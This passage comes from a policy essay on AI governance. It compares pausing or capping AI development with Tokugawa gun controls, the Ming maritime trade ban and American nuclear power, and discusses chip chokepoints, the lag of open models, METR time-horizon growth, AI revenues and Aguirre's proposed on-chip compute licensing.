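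The supply of those chips is very concentrated. One company makes the most advanced lithography machines, one manufactures most of the chips, and three (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all the high-speed memory that goes with them. The data centres are concentrated too. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found about 75 per cent of the computing power in their data set in the United States and 15 per cent in China, though the data covered at most a fifth of the world total. The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, Colossus 2, had a power capacity roughly equal to the output of a nuclear reactor, at about 946 megawatts according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

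The shogunate used the same kind of control when it gathered its gunsmiths at Nagahama, and there is some evidence that such control works on AI. In late 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, had delayed its releases after the United States tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent chips to Chinese companies. It also reported that computing capacity in the region stood unused. The article suggests that Chinese models, until recently three to six months behind, could fall as much as nine months behind. But American companies were also making distillation harder at the time, so we can't tell how much of the delay came from the chip rules.

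These controls have two weaknesses. China is developing its own chips, and DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's. Huawei could become a second centre of chip production, as Sakai was a second centre of gun production alongside Nagahama, but Washington doesn't govern Huawei as the shogun governed Sakai.

The other weakness is that followers need fewer chips than leaders. According to figures Epoch AI published in May 2026, the open model Kimi K2.5 scored nearly as high as GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, with about one-eleventh of the estimated training computation. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but Kimi K2.5 plausibly used less. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate it falls by a factor of eight in two years, so a computation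 threshold that covers every dangerous training run today would later miss some unless governments kept lowering it. However, followers may need less computation partly because they train on the outputs of leaders' models, a method called distillation, and they would lose that help if the leaders stopped releasing better models.

### How far behind the open models are

Open models trail closed ones by only months, so people have little time to study a dangerous ability in a closed model before anyone can download an open model that has it.

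Epoch AI measured how far open models lag behind the best models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The average gap was four months. The test was generous to open models, because one counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in as few as 5 per cent of the resampled scores. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the gap rose to six months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the blogger Raschka (2026) compared the dates on which open and closed models reached the same scores.

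| Estimate | Basis of comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, early 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
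| Raschka, December 2026 | Dates of matching scores | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |

The figures measure different things, so they don't show a clear trend. AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, which means that gap narrowed before Epoch's October figure.

The gap between open and closed models is probably somewhat larger than the general figures suggest. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models handle unfamiliar work better than open models with similar scores. It also predicts that Chinese open-weight developers will run short of money, which would widen the gap some months later.

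To keep a dangerous ability out of freely copied models, a pause would have to cover open developers as well as the closed companies, and begin before the open developers reach that ability. If only the closed companies stopped, open developers continuing at the same pace would make the ability available for download within a year, even if they were nine months behind.

### Progress during a negotiation

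Japan's rulers had much more time. Thirty-two years passed between the arrival of the Portuguese guns and the battle of Nagashino, and about ninety between the first controls on gunmaking and the low point in production. The shogunate could wait without much added risk, because a gun made in 1650 was hardly more dangerous than one made in 1607.

AI's abilities change within months. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, times tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds in half of its attempts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says this length has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double six times during two years of negotiation. If the best model could do one-hour tasks when the talks began, the best model when they ended could do 64-hour tasks, more than a week and a half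 of full-time work.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 89 days since 2024 and about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 8.2 | About 290 times |
| 4 months | 6 | 64 times |
| 7 months | 3.4 | About 11 times |

It also depends on how long the talks last. The first SALT agreement took two and a half years to negotiate. If the figure doubled every four months, it would grow about 180-fold in that time. The Washington naval conference took twelve weeks, in which the figure would grow by only about 60 per cent. Governments that expect to need an AI agreement could save a lot of time by working out the inspections beforehand.

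A factor of 64 in task length doesn't mean a model is 64 times as useful or as dangerous. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and a model that succeeds half the time is unreliable for much real work. The best score on Epoch's index of general capability has been rising by a steady 14 or 15 points a year, which gives no such large multiple. METR also warns, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. In the example, the best model would reach 16 hours after sixteen months, so for the last eight months the negotiators would have no reliable measurement of what they were trying to limit.

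Adoption is slower than copying. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). That is still fast compared with the pace of change in Tokugawa Japan, but most firms could give up AI now without changing how they work. Withdrawing AI from ordinary use will be harder once firms have reorganised around it.

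Kelly thought that bans last for less time as technology speeds up. In AI, fast progress is mainly a problem for people trying to stop the next model, because the model they are negotiating about may already be out of date. But fast progress can also make copies of older models matter less, because defenders soon have something better. If progress stopped, the best open models would stay close to the best models anyone had, and defenders would lose that advantage.

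### Testing the two kinds of restraint

The ease of copying models is an objection to plans that depend on recalling published models, but a much weaker one to plans that stop new training. Control over the supply of chips helps only with stopping new training, and it helps less as training becomes more efficient. A government worried about a particular ability would do best to act before any developer publishes a model that has it.

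Researchers could measure how much the chokepoint would slow followers by repeating Livermore's experiment for AI. They would give a few capable engineers who had never worked at a leading company the published papers and code, along with a fixed supply of chips, and ask them to match a closed model from a year earlier. If the engineers failed with plenty of chips, tacit knowledge would be a real barrier. If they succeeded with few, neither skill nor chips would hold followers back for long. The researchers would need to run the test both with and without access to existing models to see how much distillation helps.

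Withdrawal would be easier to test. If a government banned one open-weight model, researchers could count the companies hosting it and the downloads of its copies before and after the ban. A large fall would show that a ban can take a published model out of ordinary use. Researchers would still know little about the copies on private drives, which nobody can count.

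## Whether a technology that earns money can be given up

A government could stop the training of a dangerous AI model before anyone had a copy, but the companies and investors who expected to earn money from it would resist. The usual examples from Japan and China are weak evidence of how strong that resistance would be, because neither society gave up much income.

In peacetime Japan, guns were worth most to hunters and to farmers with wild boar in their fields, and the shogunate let both groups keep them. The decline of gunmaking mainly hurt a small number of gunsmiths. The samurai who governed the country lived on rice stipends, so they lost no income when workshops closed and had less reason to fear a revolt. The Ming court saved money when it stopped sending out the treasure fleets.

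China's private overseas trade was much more profitable. The maritime prohibition banned this trade and the ships merchants used for it, which makes it the closest pre-modern parallel to banning a technology that earns money.

### How merchants got round the Ming trade ban

The first Ming emperor imposed the ban in 1371 partly because pirates from Japan were stealing grain and kidnapping people along the coast (Zurndorfer 2023, *Human Trafficking and Piracy in Early Modern East Asia*). He also feared the remaining supporters of two warlords he had defeated there, disliked commerce and distrusted foreigners. From then on, foreigners could trade legally only as part of missions that brought tribute to the court.

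According to Ng's *Boundaries and Beyond*, anyone who shipped out silk, iron or copper coins faced a hundred blows with heavy bamboo, and anyone who traded with Japan faced beheading. Informers could claim 30 per cent of the value of the cargo. The rules also limited the size of ships. A merchant who built a ship with three masts (later two) without a permit and traded abroad in it faced beheading, and his family faced banishment to the frontier.

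People broke these rules because the trade paid well. A Ming writer explained in 1621 that fishermen and salt-makers had switched to trading because the profit was "tenfold". Rich families in southern Fujian put up the money, poorer men sailed the ships, and local officials took bribes to let them pass. Some of these families got government troops to suppress their smaller competitors, many of whom then became pirates.

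In 1547 the court put the official Zhu Wan in charge of coastal defence in Zhejiang and Fujian. At three naval stations he found only 18 of the 80 ships on record, and most of those needed repair. Some soldiers had gone twenty months without pay. He attacked the smugglers anyway, and in his reports he named their protectors among the local gentry. One of them, the scholar Lin Xiyuan, replied that the Portuguese who traded on the coast were honest merchants and had helped the government against pirates. Zhu's enemies at court persuaded the emperor to dismiss him, and he killed himself.

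Demand from Japan made the ban harder to enforce. *War, Trade and Piracy in the China Seas (1622-1683)* (Cheng, 2012) describes how a silver mine at Iwami gave Japanese merchants the money to buy Chinese silk during the period when the Ming court broke off official contact with Japan. Smugglers took over the trade, and many worked with pirates or became pirates themselves.

*Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China* (Kung and Ma, 2014) tested whether enforcing the ban caused the piracy. It found that during the strict enforcement of 1550 to 1567, the rise in pirate attacks was 1.3 times greater in coastal prefectures suited to making silk, which had the most trade to lose. According to Catalyst's summary of the paper, *What Can We Learn From 16th Century Pirates?*, attacks rose from about one a year to about thirty. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the silk prefectures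 were probably also richer, which would have given pirates more to steal.

Cheng reproduces a count of raids by province.

| Years | Jiangsu | Zhejiang | Fujian | Guangdong | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1552–1557 | 89 | 61 | 14 | 2 | 28 |
| 1558–1565 | 6 | 7 | 65 | 12 | 11 |

The average for the earlier years is close to the figure of thirty. But raids had fallen by more than half before the court relaxed the ban in 1567, so legal trade can't explain the whole recovery. Cheng gives much of the credit to the commander Qi Jiguang, whose new brigades drove the pirates south out of Jiangsu and Zhejiang.

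### Why the court relaxed the ban

Qi's brigades fought well on land but had too few ships to follow the pirates to sea. In 1562 a local writer proposed recruiting some of the smugglers at Yuegang, their main port in Fujian, where he estimated there were one or two hundred illegal two-masted junks. In 1564 the governor of Fujian asked the emperor to let registered junks trade along the coast. A later governor registered the junks in 1567 and paid for them to support the navy. The court also let private merchants sail from Yuegang to foreign ports, and the duties they paid helped fund coastal defence.

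Lim argues in *From Haijin to Kaihai* that the court reached this policy in stages and did not simply give in to the coastal population. The earlier proposals and the caution of the new rules support her argument. Direct trade with Japan stayed illegal, and in 1589 the government limited licences to 88 ships a year, although merchants wanted 110.

Trade boomed anyway. Cheng quotes estimates that Chinese junks brought home about 625,000 pesos of silver from Spanish Manila between 1586 and 1590, and 7.7 million between 1606 and 1610. Trade with Japan was still banned, but Portuguese merchants carried Chinese silk from Macao, on the Chinese coast, to Nagasaki and brought back Japanese silver. Even so, the large-scale raids had ended. Limited trade, which the court could tax, served its aims better than a total ban it couldn't afford to enforce.

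### Dual-use and general-purpose technology

A technology that improves nearly every kind of work would be harder to give up than one profitable trade. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) distinguishes general-purpose technologies from dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. A technology such as electricity is general-purpose because it keeps improving, people in many industries use it in many ways, and its full benefit depends on changes in other technologies. Factories, for instance, needed better machine tools before they could gain much from giving each machine its own electric motor.

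Dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, include all general-purpose technologies and many narrower ones. Aircraft engines kept improving and served both airlines and air forces, but they have a limited range of uses. Japanese guns, which both farmers and soldiers used, were dual-use in the same narrow way.

Ding and Dafoe compare Russia's adoption of submarines and electricity before the First World War. Russia nearly kept up with Britain in submarines, which needed only a small group of skilled engineers, but fell far behind in using electricity throughout its armed forces because it lacked the industry and trained workers. They calculate that Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930. On this evidence, a country that gave up AI in its civilian economy couldn't protect itself by keeping a few military projects.

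The same theory makes a short delay seem less harmful. Electricity took decades to change armies and navies because each use needed its own equipment and training. If AI takes as long, Ding and Dafoe suggest, the slow early period could last until around the 2050s. That estimate already looks too late for hacking, but it may be about right for logistics or manufacturing.

### How much money AI brings in

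Maas pointed out in 2022 that AI developers can sell products while they work on the next ones. Those sales have since become very large, though the figures are uncertain. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*), but a report less than seven weeks earlier had given a figure of just over $40 billion. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). Such figures are usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so they can be much higher than a company's actual revenue over the past year.

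Investment is larger still. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, up 77 per cent from 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Two of the four later raised their plans. Some of the money is for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and the companies can still cut their plans.

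Business adoption is harder to measure. McKinsey, which advises companies on AI, found in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Most American firms don't use AI yet.

At the reported rates, OpenAI and Anthropic together would take in about $135 billion a year, a little over 0.1 per cent of a world economy of more than $100 trillion. The four big companies plan to invest more than five times as much. If governments stopped AI development now, investors would therefore lose mostly expected future income, which they have already spent heavily to get. They would probably fight for it at least as hard as the Fujian families did for their trade.

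### Are AI chips like uranium?

People who want AI restrained often compare AI chips with uranium, because governments already watch uranium closely. Opponents answer that uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can follow it from the mine to the power station without knowing what anyone does with the electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, from drug research to translating a letter, and nobody has found a reliable way to detect dangerous uses without also monitoring everyone else's.

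On this view, strict controls would also give someone great power over a resource the whole economy needs. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* includes passages from 2023 in which Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett, two critics of a long pause, warned that enforcing one could lead to permanent tyranny or a worldwide police state.

The objection is strong against controlling every AI chip, but weaker against limiting how many chips one developer can use together, as the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that chips are easier to control than uranium because manufacturers can build the controls into them. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key. It could be set to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster, and to stop working when its licence ran out.

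Timing a chip's reply to a signal could also show roughly where the chip was. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres away. The regulator would learn how much computing was going on without seeing the data or the models. Most owners of ordinary computers would notice no change.

Aguirre expects people to object that this looks like the government taking over computing. Officials could still abuse their power by withholding licences from critics or competitors. As one safeguard, he suggests requiring several authorities to approve each licence.

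### The example of American nuclear power

Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the AI Impacts essay, doesn't think that stopping AI would require a police state. His main example is nuclear power. He argues that American regulators kept adding rules until new plants were no longer profitable, while the rest of the economy kept growing. Someone told in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023 might have predicted a nuclear war or an economic collapse. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8 per cent of American electricity by 2000. It has supplied about 20 per cent since the late 1980s.

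The dates need correcting, as Heninger partly does in his notes. Work on one plant began in 1978 and work on the next, the Vogtle 3 reactor in Georgia, began in 2013, so the gap between new projects was about 35 years. For much of that time, the industry kept expanding by finishing plants it had already started. Utilities finished about fifty other reactors between 1978 and Vogtle 3's opening in 2023, most of them in the 1980s, and American nuclear output nearly tripled between 1978 and 2007.

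Regulation was only one cause of the decline in American reactor orders. Orders collapsed in 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had just opened. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and borrowing had become expensive. Cheap natural gas later made new reactors even less attractive.

Reactor construction in the United States had barely recovered by the middle of the 2020s. Vogtle's second new reactor opened in April 2024, which left the country with no large reactor under construction. The two new reactors cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. In May 2025 President Trump set a goal of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030. AI is one reason for the new interest, and Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the electricity from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner planned to restart. If a building boom follows,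 a long pause will have ended partly because electricity became more valuable, and a pause in AI could end the same way if AI became more valuable.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that Americans who did without new reactors still got electricity from coal and later gas, though burning these fuels harmed their health and the climate. In Ding and Dafoe's terms, they kept a general-purpose technology and gave up only one way of producing it. If governments stopped AI altogether, nothing would replace it so easily. The nuclear case is a better comparison for a limit on only the most powerful models, because people could go on using the others.

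Heninger also includes the Ming treasure fleets, though he isn't sure they belong on a list of technologies. He thinks ending them delayed colonialism by about fifty years, but there is little sign that they would have founded colonies. He acknowledges that powerful AI might bring large profits, but says policymakers can't distinguish such promises from any other industry's hype. That argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now, when two AI companies each reportedly have revenue of more than $65 billion a year.

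### Limits on the largest systems

Aguirre wants to prevent AI that matches or exceeds the best humans in independence, range of tasks and skill all at once. Governments, led by the United States and China, would cap the computation used to train a model and the speed at which it could run. Companies could still build and sell what he calls tool AI, such as a self-driving car or a personal assistant with limited abilities. A developer whose system combined all three qualities would be strictly liable for any harm it did, and in some cases executives would face criminal charges.

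He admits that a fixed cap might not work for long. He cites a study in which the price of a given level of hardware performance fell by about 30 per cent a year, and the computation needed for a given result in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. If both trends held for large models, a training run that costs $100 million today would quickly become cheaper to repeat.

| Years from now | With cheaper hardware | With cheaper hardware and better methods |
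|---|---|---|
| 1 | $70 million | $28 million |
| 3 | $34 million | $2.2 million |
| 5 | $17 million | $170,000 |

After five years a small business could afford the training run, and regulators would have far more buyers to watch. Heninger expects methods to improve much more slowly during a long pause, because money and researchers would move to other industries. That is plausible for a full halt, but under Aguirre's plan companies would keep selling models below the cap and would have a strong incentive to get more out of the computation they were allowed.

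The Ming rule about masts was a similar limit, because officials used an easily visible feature of a ship to judge what it could do. The rule failed partly because shipwrights all along the coast could build a two-masted junk. Only a few factories can make the most advanced AI chips, so a cap on computation should be easier to enforce, at least at first.

Japan is a better precedent for such a cap than for a full halt, because the shogunate's licences let farmers get the guns they needed legally, which gave them less reason to break the rules. But a farmer's matchlock was much the same weapon as a soldier's, so the limit was on who had guns and what they did with them. Farmers also didn't need a better gun every year to keep up with their competitors, whereas businesses that use AI may well need better models, and the companies that sell those models would keep pushing against the cap.

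China's licensed trade after 1567 is closer to AI in this respect, because it was so profitable. Merchants paid their duties but still evaded the remaining ban on trade with Japan. Under a partial limit on AI, most companies might likewise accept licences while some evaded the cap where they could make the most money.

### Measuring the value and the leaks

The cost of a cap depends on how much of AI's value comes from frontier models. If last year's models would serve most customers nearly as well, companies would lose little under a cap and have less reason to evade it. McKinsey's survey gives some evidence that they would, since the share of firms reporting an effect on profit didn't rise in a year when models improved a great deal.

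*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. This suggests that something other than model quality was limiting releases. But some valuable uses, such as long programming jobs, became practical only with recent models, and a cap might prevent the next such use.

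AI companies could answer much of the question from their own records. They know what customers spend on each model and how quickly customers leave a model when a better one comes out. If the companies shared these figures, researchers could estimate what a one-year freeze would cost.

Leaks are harder to measure because smugglers hide them, but black-market prices would help show how bad they are. If restricted chips sell for only slightly more than the normal price, they are easy to get and the limit is leaking badly. A large markup suggests that the limit is working, although it also rewards anyone who breaks it, as the tenfold profits did in Fujian. Inspectors could also compare the number of chips manufacturers have sold with the number they can find. Even a small gap could matter, because one per cent of ten million chips is 100,000, enough for a very large training run if one buyer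 had collected them all.
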